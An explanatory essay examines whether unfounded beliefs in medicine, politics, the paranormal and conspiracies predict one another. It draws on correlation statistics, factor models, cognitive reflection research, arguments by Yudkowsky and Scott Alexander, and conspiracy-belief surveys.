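# Do Irrational Beliefs in One Domain Predict Irrational Beliefs in Others?

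## The question and the statistics needed to answer it

People who learn that someone holds a strange belief often lower their opinion of that person's judgement in general. Psychologists have examined this inference mainly by measuring whether beliefs in different domains, such as medicine, politics and the paranormal, tend to occur together. An unfounded belief is one that the available evidence does not support, for example that the position of the planets at birth shapes a person's character. The practical question is how much one unfounded belief reveals about a person's reliability in other domains, and the underlying theoretical question is whether people have a general ability to tell fact from fiction.

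Suppose an analyst of election polls has predicted results well for many years. A colleague then discovers that the analyst is a young-earth creationist, someone who believes that God created the earth within roughly the last ten thousand years, although geologists date it to about 4.5 billion years ago. Should the colleague now trust the analyst's forecasts less? On one view, a person who rejects so much evidence about the earth must have weak standards of evidence, which will eventually damage the forecasts too. On another, the analyst learned creationism at home but learned polling at work, where elections correct mistakes every few years, and nothing similar corrects a belief about the age of the earth. The analyst's past results may well be better evidence about the next forecast than the creationism is.

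### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The colleague's worry could rest on any of three claims:

- People who hold one unfounded belief tend to hold others.
- Skill at telling true claims from false ones carries over from one domain to another.
- Errors of reasoning have one common cause.

These claims need different evidence. Whether unfounded beliefs go together depends on which claims people accept. Skill is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and a person can accept few unfounded claims without it, simply by accepting few claims of any kind. *The Generality of Belief in Unsubstantiated Claims*, by Bensley, Lilienfeld and colleagues, summarises a 2015 study by Wood in which people who endorsed false conspiracy theories also tended to endorse statements about real conspiracies. People who rejected the false theories tended to doubt the real conspiracies as well. At least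 part of the sceptics' success therefore came from a readiness to doubt conspiracy claims, including true ones.

Unfounded beliefs can also be correlated without a cause common to all of them. Suppose three unrelated circumstances shape what people in a town believe. Some people distrust doctors, which makes them more open to homeopathy and to the story of a hidden cancer cure. Some have friends who are interested in alternative living, and pick up homeopathy and astrology from them. Some watch a video channel that mixes horoscopes with conspiracy theories, and come to accept astrology and the hidden cure. People who held any one of these beliefs would then be more likely than their neighbours to hold the other two, even though no circumstance affects all three beliefs and none is an error of reasoning.

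### Unfounded, false and irrational beliefs

Researchers who study unfounded beliefs rarely assess each claim themselves. Bensley and colleagues accepted the judgement of experts in each field, as recorded in the peer-reviewed literature. Ferrer-Urbina, Elgueta and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically unwarranted beliefs scale, development and evidence of validity*, define unfounded beliefs relative to the evidence and knowledge available at a given time, so a claim can become unfounded, or stop being unfounded, as evidence accumulates.

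The resulting collection includes the belief that venting anger reduces aggression, which psychological research contradicts; the belief that the number 13 is unlucky, which misreads chance; and the belief that the American government took part in the September 11 attacks, which conflicts with the historical record. Bensley and colleagues found no attribute that all such claims share except the lack of good evidence. Subject matter alone does not show that a claim is unfounded either, since al-Qaeda did conspire to carry out the September 11 attacks.

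An unfounded belief can be true, and a false belief is not always irrational, though usage varies on the second point. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, write that beliefs must be true to be epistemically rational, that is, rational as beliefs and not merely useful. In another widespread usage, a rational belief is one that fits the evidence its holder has. A traveller who trusts last year's printed timetable may reasonably but falsely believe that the train leaves at nine. A man who expects rain because his horoscope predicted it may be right, but he has no good reason to expect it.

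The distinction matters because a survey normally records what people believe, not how they came to believe it. Bensley and colleagues cite a sample of psychology students in which 96% believed that raising self-esteem improves academic performance and 90% that teaching works better when it matches a pupil's learning style. Controlled studies have not consistently supported either idea. Students who share a belief with nine in ten of their classmates have probably heard it from people they had reason to trust, so holding it is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Similarly, the colleague can infer rather little about how the analyst handles a sample of voters from a creed the analyst absorbed in childhood, from parents and teachers who all agreed. A habit of setting aside measurements that the analyst understands would be more worrying, since polling consists largely of measurements.

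### What a correlation predicts

Most of the evidence on whether beliefs go together consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who score high on one measure tend to score high on another, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and zero when the scores have no straight-line relationship. A correlation is hard to interpret on its own, but converting it to a probability can help.

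Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, do this with a classic set of data on the heights of fathers and sons, in which *r* is .40. A son whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average himself, against 50% if height did not run in families. For two traits that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the general formula is:

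chance of being above the median on one trait, given a position above the median on the other = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. If traits X and Y are jointly normal with correlation *r* and the same spread, Y can be written as *r*X + √(1 − *r*²)Z, where Z is independent of X and has the same spread. Plotting each person with X on the horizontal axis and Z on the vertical gives a round cloud of points, so the share of people inside any wedge drawn from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. People above the median on X fill a half-circle, an angle of π. Those who are also above the median on Y fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula.

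The table shows some of the values that Wuensch (2015) lists in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*.

| Correlation | Chance of being above the median on the second trait |
|---|---|
| .00 | 50% |
| .10 | 53% |
| .20 | 56% |
| .30 | 60% |
| .40 | 63% |
| .50 | 67% |
| .80 | 80% |
| .90 | 86% |

A correlation of .2 changes the odds only slightly. Among 100 people above the median on one trait, about 56 will be above it on the other, compared with 50 by chance. Even with a correlation of .5, which the statistician Jacob Cohen classed as large, about one in three people above the median on one trait will be below it on the other. Lobato and colleagues (2014) found correlations between .36 and .52 among paranormal, pseudoscientific and conspiracy beliefs, which correspond to a chance of about 62% to 67% that someone above the median on one type of belief is above it on another. Correlations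 of this size are good evidence of a pattern across a population, but they are a poor basis for confident judgments about one person.

Predictions are more accurate for people with extreme scores than for people who are merely above the median. At *r* = .2, someone two standard deviations above the mean on one trait (higher than about 98% of people) has a 66% chance of being above the median on the other. At *r* = .5, the chance is 88%. Measured correlations are also smaller than the true ones when a test has low reliability, meaning that it does not rank people consistently.

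### General factors and bifactor models

A survey with thirty questions yields 435 correlations between pairs of questions. Researchers can summarise them with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for the correlations among many measures. If people who score high on any one question tend to score high on all the others, a statistician can give each person one overall score and use it to predict, imperfectly, their answer to every question.

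One dimension is often not enough. Imagine a survey with six statements, two about ghosts, two about miracle cures and two about secret plots. Answers to two statements from the same domain correlate at .5, and answers to two statements from different domains correlate at .2. No single factor can reproduce both numbers across the whole table. A bifactor model can, because in it each answer reflects one general factor plus one factor specific to its domain:

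answer = *a* × general factor + *b* × domain factor + remainder

All the parts are independent, and each factor has the same spread as the answers. Two answers from different domains share only the general factor, so their correlation is *a*², which must equal .2. Two answers from the same domain also share the domain factor, so their correlation is *a*² + *b*², which must equal .5, making *b*² .3. The general factor therefore accounts for 20% of the differences between people on each statement, and the domain factor for 30%. The remaining 50% is specific to that statement, and some of it is chance.

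Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the responses of 634 Chilean adults, nearly all university students, to nine statements about pseudoscience, conspiracies and the paranormal. The bifactor model fitted better than a single general factor. A third model, with three related factors and no general one, fitted better still, though it was the most flexible and so had an advantage. The data are compatible with a general tendency to hold unfounded beliefs, but can also be explained without one.

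Treating a general factor as a cause requires a further inference. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this with two examples that produce similar statistics. If several mediocre thermometers record the temperature in many places, their readings will share a general factor, which corresponds to the real temperature that causes them. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but nobody supposes that the index makes companies succeed.

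The town with three circumstances resembles the economic index. If the circumstances are independent and equally strong, and nothing else affects the beliefs, every pair of beliefs correlates at exactly .5. A general factor that accounts for half of the variation in each belief reproduces those correlations exactly, although nothing in the town influences all three beliefs. In a passage that appears in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, van Bork and colleagues made the broader point that data in which all the correlations are positive will support a general factor model whether or not the factor exists.

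Research on intelligence, where the same dispute is a century old, suggests a second way that a general factor can arise without a common cause. In the "mutualism" model of van der Maas and colleagues, separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary improves reasoning, and better reasoning helps build vocabulary. The upper limits of the different abilities are unrelated, so no single source accounts for the differences between people, but the abilities still become positively correlated. The simplest version of the model predicts the same correlations as a one-factor model. Beliefs may support one another in a similar way. For instance, someone who becomes convinced that drug companies hide cures has a new reason to try homeopathy.

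A better fit for the bifactor model does not show that a general factor causes the beliefs. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, simulated 1,000 sets of intelligence scores from each of three models, including a network in which abilities influence each other directly. They found that bifactor models can fit data from the network better than models with a general factor at the top. The general factor in such data is a summary, like a person's "general health", which describes symptoms without causing them. A survey taken once will often fail to distinguish a common cause from beliefs that influence each other. An experiment that changes one belief and then measures the others has a better chance.

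### Cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking

Researchers who suspect a common cause usually look for it in the way people think, and their studies often use two measures. The first measures cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced this measure, a test of three short trick problems. The best known concerns a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10. The bat's price is a dollar higher than the ball's, and the test-taker must work out what the ball costs. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05.

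Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American university students. A third solved none of the problems and 17% solved all three. People who gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem estimated that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered correctly estimated 62%.

Critics objected that the test simply measures mathematical skill. Frederick and two of these critics collaborated on *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), a study of 4,407 people. Participants attempted eight trick problems and eight ordinary mathematics problems that were similarly difficult but had no tempting wrong answer. The trick problems were worse at predicting skill with numbers but better at predicting everything else measured, including a belief score that was higher for people who accepted evolution and rejected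 religion, the paranormal and impressive-sounding nonsense.

The researchers then told participants which problems they had missed and let them try again. If the test works by detecting people who do not check their answers, this help should make it less predictive. It did for choices about money and risk, but not for the overall belief score. In a separate analysis, though, reflection seemed to explain the link to beliefs better than mathematical skill did. There is therefore good evidence that reflection itself matters for beliefs, but it is less consistent than the evidence for choices.

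Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to agree or disagree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." In online samples, Stanovich and Toplak found that people with higher scores were less superstitious (correlations between −.39 and −.53) and less inclined to believe conspiracy theories (between −.19 and −.29).

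Self-reports can be inaccurate because people may describe the thinker they would like to be. The wording of the statements also matters. Some studies using short questionnaires had reported correlations as strong as −.70 between open-mindedness and measures of religious outlook. Stanovich and Toplak traced much of this to statements about revising one's "beliefs". A religious person is likely to read the word as a reference to faith, while a secular person may think of something easier to give up, such as a preference for one supermarket over another. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" cut the correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20. The scores also don't predict who avoids myside bias, the habit of judging evidence or claims in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich and Toplak regard this as a paradox, since avoiding that habit is almost the definition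 of what the questionnaire is meant to measure.

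## Arguments for and against a general ability to be right

The most explicit arguments for a general ability to tell fact from fiction come from two bloggers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, founded the online forum LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote there before starting his own blog. Neither ran an experiment, but together they described what such an ability would look like, how researchers could detect it and what researchers might mistake for it.

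### The shepherd and the scientist

In *Outside the Laboratory*, Yudkowsky considers the proverb that scientists are no wiser than anyone else once they leave work. He doubts that it is literally true, but finds it true enough to be disturbing. Suppose an apprentice shepherd learns to count sheep as they leave the fold and return, but has no idea how many apples there are when handed a few. Most people would conclude that the apprentice had never understood counting, since it works the same way for any objects.

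Yudkowsky draws the same conclusion about a scientist who runs careful trials at work but believes in a spirit world. The scientist admits to having no evidence for spirits, and explains that nobody can test a religious belief. Yudkowsky thinks this person learned to run experiments as a professional custom, without understanding that finding out about anything requires some contact with it. He would therefore trust the scientist's professional opinions less, especially on questions that overwhelming evidence has not already settled.

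The argument depends on how closely weighing evidence resembles counting. Counting is one short procedure, but judging whether a drug works requires knowing about placebo effects and patients who drop out of trials, and judging a rock's age requires knowing about radioactive decay. A scientist may also understand the rules of evidence but choose not to apply them to a belief that offers comfort or holds a family together. The PhD economist in Yudkowsky's other example, who buys a lottery ticket every week, may simply enjoy the lottery.

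His emphasis on unsettled questions makes the argument more plausible. For example, the poll analyst's creationism is better evidence of how far to trust the analyst's opinion on a question no election will test than of how accurate the next forecast will be.

### Being right against the majority

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, described a general readiness to hold views that most people reject. He guessed that someone who believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, though he knew of no experiment that showed this. He said he would be wrong if contrarian beliefs formed separate, uncorrelated clusters.

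The other trait is skill at picking correct contrarian views. Yudkowsky's example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. One person might accept it after studying the physics and deciding that the physicists who mock it are wrong. Another might accept it because they like the idea of a world in which Jesus is Batman. Yudkowsky expected the first person to be right about other things too, and thought the second would probably believe in homeopathy.

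Yudkowsky proposed separating such people on a large scale by asking ten thousand intellectuals about a long list of contrarian views. He would use three answers he considered certain as a key: there is no God, many-worlds is correct, and "philosophical zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness, are not a real possibility. If people who agreed with all three were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would take cold fusion more seriously. A pollster could also ask a thousand economists about many-worlds and compare the economic forecasts of those who accept it with those of the rest.

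Yudkowsky's method depends on a correct answer key, and physicists disagree about one of the answers, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the key is wrong, the poll ranks people by how often they agree with him. He acknowledged that his three questions have more in common with one another than with a question about diet, and that adding questions from other fields would raise the chance of a mistake in the key.

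### Four things that could imitate a general ability

Alexander brought the idea closer to a hypothesis in "The General Factor of Correctness", a post on his blog Slate Star Codex (2015). In the test he described, researchers would ask people about many controversial questions in different fields and later establish the answers. If a general factor existed, people who got one question right would get the others right more often than chance would predict.

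Alexander's running example comes from archaeology. Most archaeologists once thought the first inhabitants of the Americas were the Clovis people, who made distinctive stone spearheads about 13,000 years ago. The evidence now favours an earlier settlement. Alexander suggested, half-joking, finding the economists who accepted the earlier date when it was unpopular and investing where they advise. He then described four difficulties.

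Someone can score well just by agreeing with experts. If experts are right about 90% of yes-or-no questions in every field, and half the population always follows them while the other half tosses coins, the followers will score about 90% in every field and the coin-tossers about 50%. Scores in archaeology will then predict scores in economics, although nobody in this population has weighed any evidence. Alexander's remedy was to score only disagreements with experts, adding points when the dissenter is right and subtracting them when the dissenter is wrong. A coin-tosser who disagreed with the experts would be right 10% of the time, so only a higher rate would suggest skill.

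Some of Alexander's readers thought he had dismissed deference too quickly. Many people don't follow experts even when it would be easy, and a famous author may not be one whom specialists respect. Choosing whom to believe could itself be a skill that carries over between domains.

Intelligence or education might also explain the pattern. Readers objected that brilliant people such as Newton and the chemist Linus Pauling believed foolish things. Alexander replied that such cases are memorable because they are exceptions. Many gifted mathematicians are poor at languages, yet mathematical and language ability are correlated across the population. The broader data he knew of were inconsistent, however. Neither IQ nor education seemed to have much effect on belief in climate change, while more intelligent people seemed more comfortable with nuclear power. He suspected that some of these links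 reflected a wish to appear intelligent. If a general factor vanished once researchers controlled for IQ, it would not be a new ability, though it would still help predict the beliefs of a person whose IQ was unknown.

The factor might exist only among people who are wrong about nearly everything. Alexander gave the extreme case of a mental disorder that makes someone live in a fantasy world, so that all of their opinions are wrong. A small group of such people can have a large effect on a correlation. Suppose that 10% of people score three standard deviations below everyone else in both of two domains, and that within each group the scores in the two domains are unrelated. The correlation across the whole population will be about .45, similar to the correlations between types of unfounded belief that Lobato and colleagues reported. Among the other 90% it will be zero, so knowing that one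 of them was right about archaeology would not help predict whether they were right about economics.

Finally, a general factor might only reflect calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and the share of their answers that prove right. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated without ever distinguishing a wet day from a dry one. Alexander noted that people can improve their calibration with practice. If the general factor were only skill with probabilities, it would not show that some people are better at knowing which claims are true. Alexander was unsure how to separate calibration from knowledge of the subject. If Alice puts the chance of a Greek economic collapse at 90% and Bob says 80%, one of them may just be overconfident or underconfident, but if Bob says 10%, they seem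 to disagree about Greece.

### Alexander's survey figures

Alexander thought that calibration might nevertheless be linked to correct opinions. He said that in an unpublished study he had worked on, poorly calibrated people were more likely to believe in the paranormal, but he gave only the statistical significance, not the size of the effect. He then devised what he called a "very ad hoc" measure of calibration and applied it to a survey of LessWrong readers. Better calibration correlated with higher IQ (.14), belief in global warming (.13) and opposition to the "human biodiversity" movement (.10), which attributes many social differences between races to genes. It also correlated with expecting a global catastrophe (.08) and supporting immigration (.06). He reported that the links with opinions were independent of IQ.

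These effects are very small. With a correlation of .13, someone with above-median calibration has a 54% chance of being above the median in belief in global warming. Alexander also tested whether calibration predicted many variables, and testing that many will usually produce a few weak correlations by chance.

Another possible explanation is politics. Alexander did not say which year's survey he used, but he had published *2014 Survey Results* that January. Among readers who took the 2014 survey, belief in global warming, support for immigration and opposition to human biodiversity tended to go together, so calibration's links to them are not three separate pieces of evidence. Belief in global warming correlated at .385 with wanting higher taxes, about three times its correlation with Alexander's measure of calibration.

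The 2014 data also had problems. The 1,503 respondents had chosen to take part, and only 472 gave an IQ, which averaged 138. The survey assessed calibration with ten trivia questions, such as which planet is densest. In his first scoring, Alexander found no link between calibration and IQ, but he did find one between calibration and belief in many-worlds. A reader then discovered that some people had written "1" to mean certainty where the survey expected a percentage. They were scored as 1% sure of answers they knew, and as giving many-worlds almost no chance. When the reader removed the 30 lowest scorers, the link with many-worlds reversed direction.

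Anyone who made this mistake probably also made it on the global warming question, which asked for a percentage too. The error could have created some of the link with global warming, but not the links with immigration or human biodiversity, because those questions used a different scale. Another reader measured overconfidence by comparing how many of the ten answers each person expected to get right with how many they got right. More overconfident people had somewhat lower IQs (a correlation of −.157), but overconfidence had no significant link with belief in global warming.

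Even a very weak link could help a reader choose between two sources that otherwise seem equal. Alexander asked readers to imagine two amateur websites that analyse polls with equal competence and predict opposite winners. If one author turns out to be a young-earth creationist, a reader with no other information has a slight reason to prefer the other site.

### Local knowledge and borrowed beliefs

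The simplest argument against a general ability is that judging a claim usually takes knowledge of its subject. One of Alexander's readers imagined a world-famous economist on a radio programme about gardening. The economist's opinion on treating blackspot, a rose disease, would be worth no more than the office cleaner's, and the cleaner may well be a keen gardener. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses that phrase for experts judging matters outside their field, and concludes that they should be more modest. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, mention the chemist Linus Pauling's claims for vitamin C, which medical experts denied.

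Another reader replied that the economist might still be useful if the gardeners on the programme split evenly and each side argued its case, since someone used to weighing arguments might notice which side had the better ones. Levy and Varley take a position between the two in *Mind the guardrails*, arguing that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence may form their own opinions more often than most philosophers allow, but only if they also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. If so, part of what carries over between domains is good judgement about other people.

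Most people don't have the time or training to check most of what they believe, so they rely on people they trust. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, an essay on LessWrong, retells a story from the writer Sam Atis. Many of his friends believed that education has no benefits. They had read a book by the economist Bryan Caplan but had not examined the research, including a literature review that found substantial benefits.

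Borrowing makes correlations between beliefs hard to interpret, because people who trust the same author will acquire the same opinions, whether or not the author is right. In the LessWrong survey, Alexander noticed that the same respondents tended to accept many-worlds, atheism and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). He called the pattern an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor, after the collection of Yudkowsky's essays that many respondents had read. A pollster who applied Yudkowsky's answer key to these readers would find a cluster of "correct" contrarians, but could not tell whether they had good judgement or had read the same essays.

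In *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians*, Gram_Stone (2016) suggested counting only true beliefs that people could not have copied from those around them. Atheism would have qualified centuries ago, but is now too common. The rule is sensible but hard to apply because people can also copy beliefs from books and websites.

In one of Alexander's puzzles, economists are evenly divided between two theories, and a reader has no idea which is right. A survey had asked them ten disputed questions about archaeology, anthropology and history, and when the answers emerge, supporters of one theory prove to have done better on nine. If each question were a fair coin toss between the two camps, a given camp would win at least nine about 1% of the time. The result would be good evidence of the winning camp's better judgement if its members had reached their answers independently. If they took all ten answers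 from one well-read professor, it is evidence of the professor's judgement, and it supports their economic theory to the extent that they got the theory from the same professor.

### Lucky guesses and justified mistakes

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used a formal model to show that a correct prediction almost nobody else made can be evidence of poor judgement rather than skill. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the work by Fang's business school, NYU Stern, explains that people who overreact to signals predict extreme events more often, and so also get more of them right.

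Suppose, for example, that five of the next hundred quarters will bring an economic boom. A careful forecaster predicts a boom three times and is right twice. An excitable one predicts a boom thirty times and is right four times. The careful forecaster is right in 96 of the hundred quarters, and the excitable one in 73. Yet a magazine that profiles whoever predicted the latest boom will feature the excitable forecaster twice as often.

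Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose unusual predictions had come true once or twice gained a reputation for insight, although most of their forecasts were wrong.

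This is a serious problem for any test that looks only at unpopular ideas that later proved correct. A quiz about the settlement of the Americas and other famous reversals is like a list of booms, in that people who readily accept unusual ideas will do well on it. Alexander's scoring system is less vulnerable because it subtracts points for failed dissent. In a later essay, *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, he accepted that the same trait can produce both hits and misses, since a person unusually quick to notice patterns will find some that others missed and some that do not exist. He concluded that readers looking for new ideas should forgive a thinker's bad ones, but also that ninety-nine stupid ideas are a reason to doubt the hundredth.

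Counting the misses does not remove luck entirely. If experts are right 90% of the time, a contrarian who dissents at random on ten questions will be right about one of them on average. About 7% of such contrarians will be right about three or more, so roughly seventy in a thousand would seem gifted. Researchers would need to test those seventy again on new questions.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that a true belief may be less justified than a false one. Aristotle proposed a continent around the South Pole, and the idea remained popular for centuries. Explorers later sailed round Tierra del Fuego, Australia and New Zealand and found that none of them extended to the pole. In 1814 the navigator Matthew Flinders wrote that a southern continent had "no probability". Flinders was wrong, but one reader argued that he had better reasons for his belief than Aristotle had for his.

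Others replied that "no probability" was far too strong because so much ocean was unexplored. One made a rough calculation, starting from the fact that water covers about 70% of the earth. A person who knew nothing else might put the chance of land at the pole at 30%, and should lower it after each voyage that found none. If the voyages had a 60% chance of missing a continent that was there, the chance of a continent falls to about 20%. A sensible person in 1814 would then have been 80% confident that there was no continent, which was false. This is no sign of bad judgement, since a well-calibrated person is wrong about one in five of the things they are 80% confident of.

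A defender of Alexander's idea pointed out that true beliefs are still, in general, more likely than false ones to have come from evidence. Suppose that people who follow the evidence are right about 80% of disputed questions and people who guess are right about 50%. Each correct answer then raises the odds that someone follows the evidence by a factor of 1.6, and ten in a row raise them by a factor of about 110. But if the researcher picks questions on which the evidence of the time was misleading, people who followed the evidence would be right less often than people who guessed, and each correct answer would lower the odds that someone follows the evidence.

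Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what the evidence favoured when people formed their beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks a careful reader can already see that many-worlds is correct, despite the physicists who reject it. If he is right about such cases, dissenting correctly takes skill, but if the evidence usually favours the experts until a new discovery is made, most early dissenters who turned out to be right were lucky.

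### What each view predicts

Both sides expect some correlation between unfounded beliefs. They differ about where it should appear and what should change it.

| Kind of evidence | If people differ in a general ability | If knowledge is local and beliefs are borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Belief surveys | Unfounded beliefs go together even when they share no source, community or political side | Beliefs go together mainly when they share one of these |
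| True-or-false tests | People who separate true from false claims well in one domain do so in others, even at equal levels of intelligence and education | Skill depends on training and good sources in each domain, and little carries over |
| Experiments | Teaching people to weigh evidence in one domain improves their judgement in others | Teaching helps only in the domain taught, while discrediting a trusted source weakens every belief taken from it |

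Surveys are the weakest test of a general ability to be right, because a general willingness to hold unpopular views would also make unfounded beliefs correlate. They could still be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view if the correlations between domains were near zero. True-or-false tests are more informative because they can include true claims that sound unlikely, which a person who doubts everything will get wrong. Alexander worries about people who are wrong about everything, who could create a correlation across the whole population. A general ability should also produce a correlation among people with above-average scores.

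Experiments that correct a single belief do not test either view well. If a general ability exists, a person who learns the facts about one miracle cure gains knowledge of that cure but no new skill, so their other unfounded beliefs should not change. The local view predicts the same result unless the beliefs depend on one another or on a shared source. Alexander also wanted to test people with exceptional skill in one domain. He wanted to know whether the people who predicted international affairs best in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, could also predict sports results, industry trends and the discoveries of the next space probe.

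## Surveys of belief in conspiracy theories

Two decades before Alexander described his test, social scientists began asking people about several conspiracy theories at once, to learn whether a person who accepts one will accept others. A conspiracy theory explains an event by a secret plot among powerful people. Some are true. Members of President Nixon's staff, for example, conspired to hide their part in the Watergate burglary. The surveys deal mainly with theories that the evidence does not support.

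### Ten theories in New Jersey

*Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Goertzel, 1994) reported a telephone survey of 348 residents of south-western New Jersey. The interviewers first asked whether an organised conspiracy or a lone gunman had killed President Kennedy. They then read out nine more theories and asked whether each was definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false.

All but 6% of respondents believed at least one of the ten conspiracy theories. Of all respondents, 69% thought it likely that there was a conspiracy to kill Kennedy, and 55% thought that Ronald Reagan and George Bush had conspired with Iran to delay the release of American hostages until after the 1980 election. The survey also found that 41% thought the Air Force was hiding evidence of flying saucers, and 15% thought a government laboratory had created the AIDS virus.

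People who believed one theory were more likely to believe others, but the strength of the link varied greatly from pair to pair.

| Pair of theories | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The government spread AIDS among gay people; it spread AIDS among black people | .78 |
| The government created the AIDS virus; it put drugs into the inner cities | .52 |
| The government created the AIDS virus; the FBI helped to kill Martin Luther King | .35 |
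| Anita Hill, who accused the judge Clarence Thomas of sexual harassment, was part of a conspiracy; Japan is plotting to destroy the American economy | .29 |
| A conspiracy killed Kennedy; the Air Force is hiding flying saucers | .24 |
| A conspiracy killed Kennedy; the government put drugs into the inner cities | .08 |
| The Air Force is hiding flying saucers; Japan is plotting to destroy the American economy | .03 |

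The 45 correlations between beliefs in the ten theories average .28. At that level, someone above the median in belief in one theory has a 59% chance of being above it in another. The strongest correlations are between theories with the same subject or the same culprit. Belief in a Kennedy conspiracy, the most widely believed theory on the list, has an average correlation of only .15 with belief in the other nine, so it is a weak predictor of those beliefs.

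Goertzel explained the pattern with what he called a monological belief system, in which each belief serves as evidence for all the others. Someone who thinks the FBI killed King and the Air Force hides flying saucers will find the next theory easier to accept, and may come to explain every new event as a plot without examining it closely. Goertzel contrasted this with a dialogical system, whose holder keeps checking beliefs against the facts of each case. He didn't think all conspiracy theorists were monological, since some gather a great deal of evidence and a few give up a theory when the evidence goes against it.

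The interviewers asked what people believed but not why, so the survey could not test this explanation. Goertzel's figures suggest another source for part of the correlation. Among black respondents, 62% thought the government had deliberately put drugs into black communities, compared with 21% of the whole sample. Goertzel noted that black Americans were more likely to know about the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Anyone who knew about Tuskegee had a reason to suspect the government over both AIDS and drugs, even if neither suspicion supported the other. Differences between racial groups do not explain the whole correlation, however, because a single factor accounted for 32.5% of the variation in white respondents' answers, not much less than the 37.8% in the full sample.

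### An invented theory and two contradictory ones

Later researchers looked for correlations that a common subject or source could not explain. In 2011, Viren Swami and colleagues published research from Britain and Austria that included a conspiracy theory they had made up about the success of the energy drink Red Bull. According to Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, participants rated statements about it from 1 (completely false) to 9 (completely true). Those who believed more strongly in existing conspiracy theories also gave the Red Bull theory higher ratings. Swami's team counted this as support for Goertzel's idea. The correlation is also hard to explain by borrowing alone, because participants could not have heard the Red Bull theory from a friend or video before the study.

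For *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton chose theories that contradicted one another. They asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate 17 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concerned Princess Diana, who died in a car crash in Paris in 1997 with her companion Dodi Fayed. One was that a rogue cell in the British secret service killed her, another was that business enemies of Dodi's father were responsible, and a third was that she faked her own death.

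If conspiracy theories correlate because they support one another, theories that rule one another out should correlate negatively. But belief that a rogue secret service cell was responsible for Diana's death correlated at .61 with belief that business enemies were. Belief that she faked her death correlated at .25 with the business enemies theory and at .15 with the rogue cell theory, although the .15 could easily be due to chance. Hagen objects that the secret service and the business enemies could have worked together, so the first two theories don't contradict each other. If so, only the two smaller correlations are between contradictory theories.

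The researchers then studied beliefs about Osama bin Laden. Within six weeks of the news in May 2011 that American forces had killed him, they asked 102 students to rate the claims that he was already dead when the raid took place and that he was still alive. The two ratings correlated at .21. The students also rated the idea that the Obama administration was hiding something important about the raid. When the researchers controlled for this suspicion, the correlation fell to .09, which was not significantly different from zero.

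Wood and colleagues concluded that each conspiracy theory gains credibility from a broader belief that the authorities deceive the public, and that the theories do not support one another directly. They kept Goertzel's word "monological", but they explain the beliefs by a common cause, while he thought the beliefs supported each other, much like the abilities in the mutualism model of intelligence.

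### Suspecting is not believing

Journalists and scholars widely repeated the bin Laden result as proof that conspiracy theorists accept blatant contradictions. Hagen argues that the data contain no such people. The average rating for Diana's faked death was 1.52 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, so a student who answered 2 counted as an unusually strong supporter. Students who gave the faked death anything above the lowest rating gave the rogue cell an average of 3.47, compared with 2.75 among the rest. Even these more receptive students leaned towards disbelief in both theories.

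In the bin Laden study, the ratings combined how much participants agreed with each idea and how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering they found it. Two incompatible ideas can both be worth considering. Hagen uses an example from the philosopher Lee Basham, in which a person who has lost their keys may think the keys are quite likely in the front door and quite likely in the kitchen, without thinking they are in both places.

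Hagen makes a similar point about Red Bull. Participants could not answer "don't know", so they had to guess from their general opinion of how often companies behave this way. People who think such plots are common should find a new one more plausible. The trusting participants appeared to be the better judges because the researchers had invented the theory. If the question had been about an obscure real conspiracy, the suspicious participants would have appeared to be the better judges, as Wood's later study of documented conspiracies suggests.

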